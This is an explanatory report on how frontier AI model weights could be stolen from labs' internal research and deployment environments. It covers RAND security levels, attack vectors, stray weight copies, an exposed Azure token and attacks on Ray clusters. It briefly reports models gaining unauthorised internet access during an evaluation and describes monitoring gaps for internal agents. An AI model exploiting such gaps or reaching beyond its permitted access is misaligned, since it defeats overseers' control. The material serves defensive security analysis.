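# Security of internal research and internal deployment environments at AI labs

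## What are internal research and deployment environments, and what can be stolen from them?

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind train large AI models and sell access to them. Before customers can use a new model, the company's staff test it, adjust it, run experiments on it and have it write code. Some models never reach customers. A company's internal research and deployment environments are the computer clusters, storage, accounts and programs that staff use for this work. At any given time, these environments are likely to hold the most capable models in existence, and the people working in them need considerable freedom to do their jobs. An intruder who wants a lab's best model might therefore do better to attack the systems researchers use than the ones that serve customers.

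### Weights, and why nobody can recall a copy

The main target for theft is the model's weights. A large language model is a very long list of numbers. Training starts with roughly random numbers and gradually adjusts them, using a huge amount of text and other data, until the model predicts well. The final numbers are the weights, and nearly all of the model's abilities are stored in them.

Much of the vocabulary for protecting these environments comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report by an American nonprofit research organisation. The report concentrates on weights because they are the product of all the expensive inputs to a model. Training OpenAI's GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed, would have taken a single graphics processor an estimated several thousand years and reportedly cost $78 million. Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. Running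 a finished model is much cheaper, at under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) by RAND's estimate. A thief who has the weights therefore avoids the expense of training, but still needs computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the plan by which the weights fit together. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights themselves.

RAND puts the weights of frontier models, the most capable of their time, in the terabytes (a terabyte is a trillion bytes), and Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 describes the company's own weights as "multi-terabyte". A trillion weights at two bytes each fill two terabytes, which take about four and a half hours to send over a line that carries one gigabit per second, and less than half an hour over a line ten times faster. RAND considers this size an advantage for defenders, since a transfer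 that large is easier to notice or block than a short document. The advantage is limited, partly because two terabytes also fit on a portable drive.

Once a copy of a model leaks, the lab cannot get it back. The original stays in place, so the lab may not notice anything wrong, and whoever holds the copy can duplicate it as often as they like without losing quality. By RAND's count in 2024, a leading model had already leaked for good at least once and possibly twice. The press reports it cites concern Meta in March 2023 and the French company Mistral in January 2024.

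The lab also loses control over how people use the model, because many of the restrictions on the model are enforced outside its weights. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added safeguards that pass certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Someone running stolen Fable 5 weights on their own machines could leave that step out.

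### Five environments, and one model's way through them

RAND considers five settings where a lab has to protect a model: training, the research environment, internal deployment, public deployment and on-premises deployment. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's most capable model in February 2026, passed through most of them.

During training, a large cluster of processors produces the weights and saves copies along the way so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. In the research environment, staff may fine-tune the trained model, which means training it further towards a particular behaviour, or test what it can do. RAND excludes research on small models from this category because there is much less there worth stealing. For Opus 4.6, this kind of work included capability tests, an audit for dangerous goals, and an examination of a variant that was less likely to refuse requests.

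Anthropic writes that it deployed Opus 4.6 inside the company before releasing it, as it had done with its other frontier models. Staff usually increase their use of a new model over several days or weeks before treating it as the default. Employees then used Opus 4.6 in research, model training, security and safeguards, sometimes letting it run without a human operator.

At the public stage, customers' programs send requests to the model and receive answers through an application programming interface, or API. Customers could reach Opus 4.6 directly from Anthropic or through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. On-premises deployment, in which a separate organisation runs the model independently, is the only setting missing from Anthropic's entry for Opus 4.6. The closest match in the company's inventory is Claude Gov, a family of models with extra training for national security work.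 It runs in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds for users with security clearances, and Anthropic did not monitor how they used it.

A model can remain in these settings after its release. Staff kept using Opus 4.6 after customers got it, and researchers kept studying it. Definitions of internal deployment differ on whether to include models that customers can also use. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, reserve the term for making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object that this leaves out released models that do sensitive work inside the lab. They define the term by the work: AI research and engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research, and maintaining the underlying infrastructure.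 The wider definition is more useful for questions of theft, because releasing Opus 4.6 did not make its weights less valuable or close the internal routes to them.

### What Anthropic runs for itself

Outsiders know little about which models labs use internally, but Anthropic's risk reports give an unusually detailed view of one company. The February report ends by listing the company's models in eight categories. Most are commercial: the current Claude models, the older ones, Claude Gov, fine-tuned versions, and small models that do narrow jobs such as detecting misuse. One category covers internal-only models, which are used for research and for narrow purposes such as producing training data or scoring another model's answers so that training can reward the better ones. None of these internal models was more capable than Opus 4.6, the best model Anthropic sold at the time, and none had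 comparable access to the company's tools and systems.

That had changed by April. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview described the model as the company's new most capable one, already used heavily inside the company for coding, data generation and other work. Outside the company, only certain customers had access, through a limited research preview.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 covered an unreleased system called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, staff used it "heavily" alongside the released Mythos 5, for the same sorts of work. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions that it routinely trains and evaluates but doesn't intend to release.

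How far Model 2 surpassed Mythos 5 depends on the measure. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a close reading of the August document, quotes Anthropic's description of Model 2 as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", without a jump like the earlier one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Model 2 led by 1.5 points on the AECI, a general capability score, which Mowshowitz reckons is about a month of progress. Its lead was much wider on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, where it scored 62.8% against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic may have specialised the model for internal tasks, which is a guess but would fit both results. Anthropic was less sure of its assessment than in earlier reports, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered improvements. The August report covers events up to 15 July, and by September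 Anthropic had documented two newer models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

Even so, Model 2 clearly fits a prediction made the year before by Stix and colleagues, who expected labs to keep a growing number of advanced systems to themselves, possibly for as long as those systems were in service. They reasoned that a model able to do the work of AI researchers, a lab's scarcest and most valuable labour, helps whichever lab is ahead to get further ahead, and that selling access to it may be worth less. Caution can also delay release. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking capabilities. Such a delay may well be right, but it also means that a model with possibly dangerous abilities spends longer solely in the internal environment.

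### Three different losses

Theft of the weights is the most serious loss because it cannot be undone and the thief can run the model without limits or monitoring.

An intruder can also make unauthorised use of the running model without taking its weights. The intruder obtains an employee's login, for example, or a key that lets a program send requests, and uses it to query an internal endpoint, the network address that receives requests for the model. Once the lab notices, it can cut off the access, and if it has kept logs it can see what the intruder asked, but it can't take back the answers. With a model like Model 2, which has no public version, this would be an outsider's only way of using it short of stealing it.

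An attacker may also be able to copy a model by using it. In distillation, the attacker collects a model's answers and trains another model to imitate them. In model extraction, the attacker tries to reconstruct the model from its responses. RAND lists both as ways to steal weights. Most of the experts it consulted agreed that nobody really knew how feasible such AI-specific attacks were or would become.

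Research know-how, meaning the techniques and design choices that make a lab's next model better than its last, is the hardest loss to define. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a companion to the report on weights, describes it as spread over source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads, and some of it can leak in a brief conversation or through a glimpse of a screen. A thief who has only the know-how still needs data, processors and money to build a model, so the immediate danger is smaller than with stolen weights, but the know-how may also help with every later model. A defence against one loss can be useless against another. For example, a limit on how fast data may leave the network would slow the copying of several terabytes but wouldn't stop engineers from revealing know-how in conversation.

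### Who might try, and by what routes

Stopping a foreign intelligence service requires very different security from stopping an amateur. To give labs and governments a common scale, RAND sorted attacking operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, drawing on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, which is the protection a system needs to stop attackers of that class. The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL3 also has everything in SL1 and SL2.

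| Class | Typical attackers | Level | Some of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks | SL1 | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates |
| OC2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | SL2 | Weights on servers only, logging of sensitive actions, outside security reviews |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees and other insiders | SL3 | Interfaces that make weights hard to copy, an insider threat programme, two independent layers of security |
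| OC4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | SL4 | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| OC5 | The most capable states in their few top-priority operations | SL5 | Weights on a completely isolated network (except in production use), eight independent layers |

The levels are not evenly spaced. The top cyber-capable states can mount OC4 operations more than a hundred times a year, while a single OC5 operation has the equivalent of about a thousand specialists working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND also words its SL5 claim more cautiously, saying that an SL4 system "can likely thwart" its attackers but that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 out of reach and thought achieving it would probably require help from the national security community. The experts largely agreed on the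 two lowest levels but much less on the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn SL5 into requirements for AI data centres.

The step from SL2 to SL3 is the important one for internal environments because protection against insiders starts at SL3. RAND's SL2 does not try to stop insiders, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Anthropic's stated aims fall between the two levels. Its stronger set of protections, ASL-3, is meant to stop unsophisticated insiders and most non-state attackers, including criminal groups and corporate spies. But it excludes "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request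 temporary access. In a research organisation, that definition could cover a fair number of ordinary employees.

As for the routes, RAND lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code on the lab's machines (4 vectors)
- misusing existing credentials, for instance by tricking an employee out of a password (4)
- undermining the access control system itself (4)
- bypassing the main security system altogether (3)
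- AI-specific attacks, including distillation and extraction (5)
- unusual access to data or networks, such as wiretaps or reading a machine's stray emissions (3)
- physical access, from a planted device up to an armed break-in or a military takeover (7)
- the supply chain, meaning outside software, equipment and vendors (3)
- human intelligence, such as bribery, extortion or getting an agent hired (5)

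Attackers have already used the great majority of these 38 methods against real systems. Probably only attackers at OC4 or above could carry out eight of the methods, but a criminal group or an insider might manage the other 30.

Strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another, since each can be an independent path to the weights. RAND gives the example of a lab whose security is otherwise comprehensive but which has an additional, less secure copy of the weights that a thief can steal instead. A lab that uses a model for research, internal work and public products at the same time has many occasions to make such a copy.

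## Are weights used internally less protected than weights that serve customers?

The public evidence doesn't show that weights used internally are easier to steal than weights that serve customers, and some specialists in internal deployment think they may be harder. People might suspect that the research environment holds the least protected copy of a model because researchers need freedom to experiment, while a lab can lose customers if its production service fails.

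### Why internal weights might be easier to take

Customers send text to an endpoint and get text back without ever accessing the model's weights, and the engineers who run that service mostly work with software that changes in planned releases. A researcher who fine-tunes a model creates a new version of its weights, and one who studies its inner workings has to read its internal values while it runs. RAND points out that most uses don't require flexible read access to the full weights, so a lab could give many researchers a restricted interface without giving them access to the files. Labs have not disclosed how many people still have more access than they need.

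Research code is also more varied. Staff write experiments that may run only once, and they increasingly have AI agents write them. In February 2026, Anthropic ran some but not all of its autonomous coding agents in sandboxes. Staff occasionally ran small prototypes from their own development environments without further supervision, though usually with restricted permissions. Anthropic blocks unapproved programs on employees' devices, but its description of that control doesn't mention the clusters, where large experiments have to run.

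Experiments can leave behind saved snapshots or fine-tuned versions of a model, and a lab can't guard a copy it has lost track of. Anthropic's public inventory groups models into categories instead of listing each one, so outsiders can't tell how many versions exist. The company may well keep a more detailed list internally.

Outbound traffic may be harder to limit on research clusters than on production servers. A production server mainly sends out text. A thousand-token answer takes up roughly four kilobytes, so two terabytes of weights are the size of about 500 million such answers. A lab could therefore set a fairly low limit on each production server's outbound traffic without customers noticing. But researchers sometimes need to move datasets and whole models between clusters, and a limit low enough to stop a thief might also block those transfers.

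Test environments have turned out to be more open than labs believed. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, which it disclosed in July. The models were running without cyber safeguards for an evaluation, and a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment let them reach the internet. According to Mowshowitz, 141,006 runs had this unintended access. The office of US Rep. Casar wrote in a letter to Anthropic that, by the company's own account, the earliest incident went undetected for about three months.

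These incidents are weak evidence about how well weights are protected. An AI agent normally acts through tools in the test environment while its weights stay on the servers that run it, so a flaw in the test environment doesn't by itself give anyone access to the weights. The incidents do show that limits on outbound traffic can fail in research work and that a lab can take months to notice.

### The SL3 estimate

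Bearman (2026), in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, argues that frontier AI companies have not matched their security to the capabilities and safeguards of the models they use internally. Several of the types of model that Bearman wants labs to keep track of are more dangerous by design than the ordinary public versions:

- "Helpful-only" models lack the built-in safeguards that make a public model refuse dangerous requests. Staff use them in research and safety tests.
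- "Model organisms" are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave, for example by cheating on tasks or hiding their abilities, in order to study the behaviour.
- Maliciously fine-tuned models have extra training on, say, biological data, so that the lab can learn how much a misuser could get out of a model after release.

Some internal versions may never go through the evaluations that would trigger stronger security, because the lab does not plan to release them. Bearman therefore wants labs to guard their riskier internal models more strictly than their public ones.

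Bearman estimates that security at frontier AI companies is "broadly equivalent" to RAND's SL3, the level meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders but not states. This is an outsider's estimate, and Bearman doesn't show the reasoning behind it. Bearman adds in a footnote that some measures come closer to SL4. Anthropic blocks unapproved programs, which is an SL4 measure. Its limits on outbound bandwidth only partly meet the SL4 standard, because Anthropic enforces them in the network and SL4 requires hardware enforcement.

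Other evidence suggests a lower security level. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) cites the Gemini 2.5 model card, in which Google claims alignment with SL2. Google may have improved its security since then. According to the article, it is impossible to say exactly which level each company has reached.

Anthropic's stated aims also fall short of SL3, because they don't cover insiders who can get access to the systems that process the weights. The estimate might be about right for protection against outside criminals but too high for protection against the company's own staff, who matter most in a research environment.

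A single security level for a whole company can't show whether its internal environment is less secure than its production service. Bearman's complaint is that internal models get less protection than they need, which could be true even if a lab guarded all its weights in the same way. Bearman doesn't claim that internal environments are less secure than production services.

The incidents in the essay don't answer the question either, because Bearman doesn't report a theft of weights in any of them. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. In March 2026 a misconfigured content system at Anthropic revealed information about Mythos Preview early, and the company accidentally exposed the source code of its Claude Code application. In April, unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview itself through a contractor's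 access.

### Why internal weights might be harder to take

Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) write in a footnote to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that a model used internally is "likely no easier (and possibly harder)" to steal than a public one. They don't give reasons for this anywhere in the paper.

The claim is much narrower in context. The paper is a guide to what labs should report to regulators, and the footnote explains why it leaves out outside hackers unless they work with an insider. Delaney and colleagues treat rogue employees and contractors, and misbehaviour by the models themselves, as the two main threats from internal models. They also warn that the attack surface grows as internal models become part of work such as code review and security monitoring. Bearman is a co-author, so the two positions are probably less opposed than they look.

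There are plausible reasons for the footnote. A lab's staff usually keep using a model after its release, so the model keeps its internal routes to theft and gains new ones through the machines that serve customers and the companies that host them. A model that never leaves the lab has only the internal routes. If the lab applies the same internal protections to both, the unreleased model shouldn't be easier to steal.

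That condition may not hold, since a lab might guard its flagship model closely but keep experimental versions in ordinary research storage. The unevaluated versions that worry Bearman are the most likely to end up there.

A model that only staff use can run on fewer machines in fewer places than a popular model that serves customers. Each group of processors that answers requests needs the weights in its memory, so a popular model has to be loaded onto many machines, often in several companies' clouds. RAND notes that customers expect such a service to be online all the time, which makes it hard to isolate.

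Anthropic seems to share the concern about location. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post about the company's report on the security blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects weights to become harder to protect, partly because new computing capacity keeps coming online at providers whose security varies in maturity.

According to *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, corporate espionage teams at the big cloud companies that host Claude could extract its weights "without too much difficulty", though at great risk to their business and reputation. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) contains its safety commitments, and the company says it aims to protect its weights against corporate spies. There is an exception for insiders, but the post argues that it doesn't cover employees of Amazon or Google because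 they are not Anthropic's insiders. A postscript raises the same concern about Microsoft, which had just agreed to host Claude.

If this is correct, it is the best public argument that production is more exposed than internal use. But it doesn't settle whether someone with access to a machine can read the weights on it. That depends on how the lab encrypts the weights and who controls the keys, which Anthropic's published list of ten security controls doesn't cover.

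The argument may also apply to internal models. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* describes the company's computing as spread across Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and other providers. In October 2026 Anthropic was still building up its own data centres. An unreleased model such as Model 2 therefore probably also ran on other companies' machines, and the lab's advantage would be that it could choose a few well-guarded sites. It is not publicly known whether labs use that advantage.

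Internal work also involves outside companies. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to get a key to several Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview. They could query the models but took no weights.

### The two environments side by side

The table mainly describes Anthropic, because it has published the most. "Documented" means the company, or someone reporting on its documents, has described the fact. "Inferred" means the fact follows from how such systems generally work, and "unknown" means there is no public information.

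| | Internal research and deployment | Production serving |
|---|---|---|
| People with access to weights | **Unknown.** Research probably requires more of the lab's own staff to have access | **Unknown.** Probably fewer of the lab's staff, but possibly some at cloud partners |
| Number of copies | **Inferred.** Few running copies of an unreleased model, plus snapshots and variants | **Inferred.** Many, to serve customers through several clouds |
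| Variety of code | **Documented.** Includes prototypes and AI agents, not all in sandboxes | **Inferred.** A narrower set of tested software |
| Outbound traffic | **Inferred.** Large transfers are part of the work, so tight limits are harder | **Inferred.** Mostly small answers, so tight limits are easier |
| Monitoring of what models do | **Documented.** Partial, with large gaps | **Documented.** Automatic screening for misuse, with some exemptions |
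| Monitoring of who reads weights | **Unknown.** Central logging exists, but its coverage here is not public | **Unknown.** The same applies |
| Outside partners | **Documented** for labelling vendors, who can query models; **inferred** for cloud hosts | **Documented.** Amazon, Google and Microsoft |
| Exposure to the public | **Documented.** No public service for internal-only models | **Documented.** Customers can send requests directly |

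Monitoring needs two rows because the best-documented gaps concern what models do. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's automatic monitors check all responses of one common type from internal agents, but only 0.2% of some other traffic and as little as 0.02% of the rest. They also miss some employees and some work on sensitive clusters. These gaps make it harder to spot a misbehaving agent or an employee misusing a model. But even a complete log of conversations wouldn't show a thief copying the weight files directly.

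To protect the weight files themselves, Anthropic requires a second employee to approve access requests, limits how fast data can leave "sensitive environments", and looks for anomalies in its central logs. It doesn't say which environments count as sensitive or whether the rules are equally strict for research and serving. The August report has caveats on six of the ten controls, but Anthropic redacted the caveats, and readers can't tell which controls they apply to.

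Counting the rows would not show which weights are less protected, because a thief needs only one path that works. A disgruntled researcher would start in the research environment. A cloud provider's technician might reach production machines and perhaps rented research clusters. A hacker with no existing access can send requests to the public service, but may get closer to the weights by taking over an employee's account. The public evidence makes the footnote by Delaney and colleagues plausible for outside attackers and the opposite view plausible for insiders, but it is too thin to establish either.

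### Harder to steal can still mean a better target

Some of the disagreement comes from confusing how easy a model is to steal with how much a thief would gain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 3% chance of stealing a lab's released model and a 2% chance of stealing its unreleased one, at the same cost. If the unreleased model is worth twice as much, it is the better target even though it is harder to steal. Strong warnings about internal models are therefore compatible with the footnote.

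Delaney has made both points. In the AI Frontiers article, Delaney and Ashwin Acharya argue that a country wanting to catch up with the frontier would have to take internal models "hot off the GPU racks", because waiting for a release would leave it months behind. In *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, they call internal systems "a prime target for theft" and consider the industry's security likely insufficient against sophisticated attackers such as states. These are good reasons to protect internal models well, but they don't show that labs currently protect them worse than public ones.

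The extra value of an internal model to a thief varies. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its launch. Anthropic had Mythos Preview for six weeks before announcing it, and by one general measure Model 2 was only about a month ahead of Mythos 5. A short lead is worth less to a thief who needs weeks to get the stolen model running. But it could be worth much more if the model speeds up AI research, because the thief could use the stolen model to build the next one.

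Delaney and colleagues note that someone with stolen weights can fine-tune the safety measures away, so stealing a helpful-only version, which lacks them, mostly saves the thief that step. Stealing a version with extra training in a dangerous subject could give the thief abilities that the public model lacks.

Tighter control over legitimate access can also make theft more attractive. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic expects this to happen as it checks customers more carefully and makes its models harder to distil. An internal-only model is the extreme case, because outsiders have no legitimate way to use it.

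### What evidence could decide it

Delaney and colleagues list much of the evidence that would help answer this question. They want labs to report roughly how many employees and contractors can query an internal model, fine-tune it, or access its weights, including the weights of retired but still highly capable models. They also ask how many people can use versions with reduced safeguards, whether the lab logs every interaction, and which operations need a second person's approval. Their list includes penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in, that simulate an insider helped by a foreign intelligence service.

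To compare the two properly, labs would need to produce the same figures for production and count the copies in each environment. A more direct test would be to give one team equal time to try to reach the same weights from several starting points, such as a researcher's account, a serving machine and the public internet. This would replace much of the present guesswork, though it would miss some routes, such as bribery.

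The public might never see the results. Delaney and colleagues recommend giving regulators the details about insiders in a confidential annex, because those details could help a malicious employee. A lab could still publish less revealing facts, such as whether every copy of a model gets the same protection wherever it runs.

Labs themselves may not know the full answer. In October 2026 Anthropic was still working towards comprehensive, central records of its critical AI development activities, which it aimed to have by 1 January 2027.

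## How do ordinary research tools and habits expose weights?

Running a model requires loading its weights into the memory of graphics processors (GPUs). Most research software does this by loading the complete set through the researcher's own program, which can then save the weights anywhere it has permission to write. Researchers also tend to leave extra copies behind, usually because they wanted a job to start faster or were afraid of losing work.

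RAND warns about extra copies of weights, including backups, local copies that research teams made on purpose, files left over from training, and copies that a researcher meant to delete but didn't. Its precedents come from other fields. Attackers obtained Uber's user data through database backups in a less secure environment, and a thief stole a laptop on which a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee kept records on 17.5 million people.

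### From storage to the processor

Labs store a model as a checkpoint, a set of files that hold all its weights at one point in training. When a researcher starts a job, the storage system checks that the account behind the job may read those files, then sends them over the network to the job's machines, which load them into ordinary memory and then into the GPUs. A two-terabyte model must be split across at least eleven GPUs with 192 gigabytes of memory each, so the job holds the whole model even though no single GPU does.

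Encrypting the stored files protects them against someone who steals a disk, but not against a program that has permission to read them, because that program receives the decrypted weights. While the job runs, the researcher's code can read the weights, and usually so can anyone with administrator rights on the machines. Every library the code uses can read them too, which is why a poisoned software package is so dangerous here. When the job ends, the GPU memory is freed, but a copy may stay on the machines' local disks so that the next job doesn't have to fetch two terabytes again.

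Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the program has to read the old weights and save new ones. Researchers may keep several snapshots to see which behaves best, and each is a complete model. A snapshot that allows training to resume also includes running averages that help determine how far to adjust each weight next, and these can make it several times larger than the model itself. A lighter method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones. The resulting file may be less than 1% of the model's size and is of little use to a thief who doesn't have the original.

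Most evaluations can run through an internal endpoint, without access to the weights. A team may still load its own copy, for instance to test a variant that no endpoint offers. To use fewer GPUs, it may compress the copy by storing each weight in fewer bits. RAND points out that 4-bit versions of models perform decently, so labs should assume that a thief needs only four bits per weight. Compression to four bits cuts a two-terabyte model with 16-bit weights to 500 gigabytes.

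Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how a model arrives at its answers, need the deepest access. They study activations, the numbers that each layer of the model passes to the next while it processes a text. Their tools attach small pieces of code, called hooks, to chosen layers to record or change the activations. To do this, a tool typically loads the whole model into the researcher's program, where the weights are ordinary variables that a single command can save to a file. According to RAND, popular debugging and interpretability software fails its SL3 requirements because it gives full access to the weights.

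The files this work produces can also be sensitive. If saved activations include enough of the inputs and outputs of part of a layer, someone may be able to calculate the weights in between. When a program crashes, some systems write the contents of its memory to disk for debugging, and this dump may contain the weights themselves if they were in memory at the time.

In Rodriguez and Harris's podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024), Nevo, whose team wrote the RAND report, roughly estimates the risk of broad access. Suppose 50 employees have full read access and the lab is 98% confident that any given one of them won't leak the weights. If the risks are independent, the chance that nobody leaks them is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%, so a leak is more likely than not. The result depends heavily on the 98%, which is a guess. At 99.9%, the chance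 of a leak falls to about 5%. Nevo doubts that the head of any lab knows 50 people well enough to be even 98% sure of them, given that someone might bribe them, threaten them or appeal to their ideals.

### One model after a week

Routine work can create many copies of a model's weights. Suppose a lab finishes training a trillion-weight model, and three teams use it from Monday to Friday. The lab keeps the original and a replica in central storage. The fine-tuning team saves a snapshot every day. The evaluation team runs the model on two groups of servers, each of which keeps a copy on its local disks, and also makes a 4-bit version. The interpretability team copies the model into its own folder and converts it to the format its tools need, and an automatic backup then copies the folder.

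| Where the copies are on Friday | Complete copies | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Central storage: original and replica | 2 | 4 TB |
| Fine-tuning team: daily snapshots | 5 | 10 TB |
| Evaluation team: local disks of two server groups | 2 | 4 TB |
| Evaluation team: 4-bit version | 1 | 0.5 TB |
| Interpretability team: working copy and converted copy | 2 | 4 TB |
| Automatic backup of the interpretability folder | 2 | 4 TB |
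| **Total** | **14** | **26.5 TB** |

The lab planned to keep two copies and now has fourteen. The five snapshots differ slightly from the original but have nearly all of its abilities. If the interpretability team deletes its folder, two copies remain in the backup until the backup expires. A thief might prefer the 4-bit version, which would take a little over an hour to send at one gigabit per second, instead of four and a half hours.

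RAND's SL2 requires a lab either to prevent staff from making copies that break its storage rules or to search its network for them regularly. A search for exact duplicates of the original files would find at most six of the fourteen copies, because the snapshots, the 4-bit version and the converted files contain different bytes. A search for unusually large collections of files would find more, but it would also flag many legitimate datasets. SL3 is stricter, requiring that weights stay in a small number of centrally managed places and that researchers can't simply make another copy.

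Real labs may do much better than the lab in this example. Storing and moving terabytes is slow and expensive, so researchers have good reason to work from the central copy, and a lab can build its tools to keep them there. RAND said only that researchers "may" copy weights to a separate server, and that was in 2024.

### Links and keys that last too long

Copies of weights are easier to steal if the storage that holds them is too open. Ordinary AI research tools and access led to security failures in three well-known cases, at Microsoft, among users of a program called Ray, and at ByteDance. None is a proven theft of frontier weights.

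Researchers often work in notebooks, documents that combine code with its results. A notebook that reads from storage needs a credential, such as a password or secret key, and the quickest way to provide one is to paste it into the code. Everyone who receives the notebook then also receives the credential, which may still work months after the project has ended. Programmers also leave credentials in other kinds of code. RAND cites an estimate that 5.5 in every 1,000 changes submitted to GitHub, the main site for sharing code, contain an unprotected secret.

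In July 2020, Microsoft's AI researchers put a link on GitHub that let people download free image recognition models from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The link included a shared access signature (SAS) token, a string of characters that lets anyone who has it access a storage account without logging in. Whoever creates a token chooses which files it covers, what its holder may do with them and when it expires.

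Wiz, the security company that found the link, reports in *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* that the token covered the entire storage account and let its holder change and delete files as well as read them. The token expired in October 2021, but a day later somebody extended it to October 2051. Besides the public models, the account held 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' workstations, with passwords, secret keys and over 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees. Wiz told Microsoft on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft disabled the token two days later, nearly three years after it first appeared.

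An administrator could easily have missed the problem, because the storage account was private and looked private. The user's browser generates this type of token, so Azure has no record of its creation. The only way to cancel one is to replace the key that signed it, which also cancels every other token signed with that key. Microsoft (2023) admits that its scanner for exposed secrets in its public code found this link, but that the alert was marked as a false positive.

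Microsoft says the incident exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk, while Wiz emphasises the passwords to Microsoft services in the backups and the possibility of tampering with the public models. Neither company reports that an attacker used the link, and the models were already public. But the same mistake on an account holding unreleased checkpoints would expose all of them.

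The link no longer works, and Microsoft has fixed the fault in its scanner. It has also extended GitHub's checks of public code to flag tokens with excessive permissions or distant expiry dates, and it recommends that tokens last an hour or less. The mistake isn't limited to AI research, since Trend Micro found over-permissive Azure tokens in another part of Microsoft.

### Cluster software built for trusted networks

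R Street Institute's *Lessons Learned from the “ShadowRay” Campaign* describes Ray as a widely used open-source program for dividing large AI jobs, such as training, tuning and serving models, among many machines. By default, anyone who can reach a Ray cluster's control interface can run jobs on the cluster without logging in. Ray's developers don't consider this a flaw, because they intend Ray only for tightly controlled networks, but many users have put it on the open internet.

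The first known campaign against Ray ran from September 2023 to March 2024, according to *ShadowRay*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK's public catalogue of attacks. The victims were in education, cryptocurrency, biopharma and other sectors. Oligo Security, which uncovered the campaign, found that attackers had controlled some machines for at least seven months. The attackers used the clusters to mine cryptocurrency and also took secrets and data from AI work in progress.

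Attacks on Ray servers continued after the first wave was publicized. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) reports a second wave and more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first. Some of these were honeypots, decoys that security researchers set up to attract attackers. Once inside a cluster, the attackers used Ray's own scheduling features to run their software on every machine. On some clusters they used only about 60% of the processing power so that the owners would be less likely to notice. One victim's server was connected to a network drive with a 240-gigabyte compressed archive of source code, models and datasets.

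*New Intelligence Links TeamPCP to ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2026) describes connections from one victim's Ray cluster to an attacker's server that stayed open from late September to 2 November 2025. This is uncomfortable evidence about detection, because a thief who wanted a model would have had plenty of time to copy it. Lumelsky and Elbaz write that the attackers could have stolen companies' proprietary models from such machines, but they don't show that this happened or name a frontier lab among the victims. Most of the activity they describe served to mine cryptocurrency.

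That later article attributes the second wave to TeamPCP, a criminal group that was still targeting Ray in early 2026 and later poisoned widely used software packages. CERT-EU's *Cyber Brief (August 2026)* (2026) reports the arrest of two alleged members in Australia. Ray's maintainers have published advice on safe deployment and a tool that checks whether a cluster is open to the internet, and in late 2025 they added an optional login token. These measures only work if users adopt them. Avi Lumelsky sees the same problem with open-source AI tools in general, saying in CyberScoop's *Open-source software’s archenemy TeamPCP goes back further than anyone thought* that developers aren't used to having so much of the responsibility for security.

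RAND says that many leading AI companies use Ray. A frontier lab probably wouldn't leave a Ray cluster open to the internet, but a missing login is also a risk inside the company's network. An employee without permission to read weights, or someone who has taken over an employee's laptop, might be able to submit a job to a cluster that can read them. The lab can prevent this by requiring a login to the interface and giving each team's jobs a separate account that can reach only the models the team needs.

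Other tools share Ray's weakness. In Rodriguez and Harris's 2024 interview, Nevo calls machine learning infrastructure "shockingly insecure" compared with other software and blames the rush to market. He says some standard tools come with documentation warning that they aren't meant for secure environments. Large labs have since had time to replace or wrap the worst of these tools, but his explanation for the problem still applies.

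### Model files that can run code

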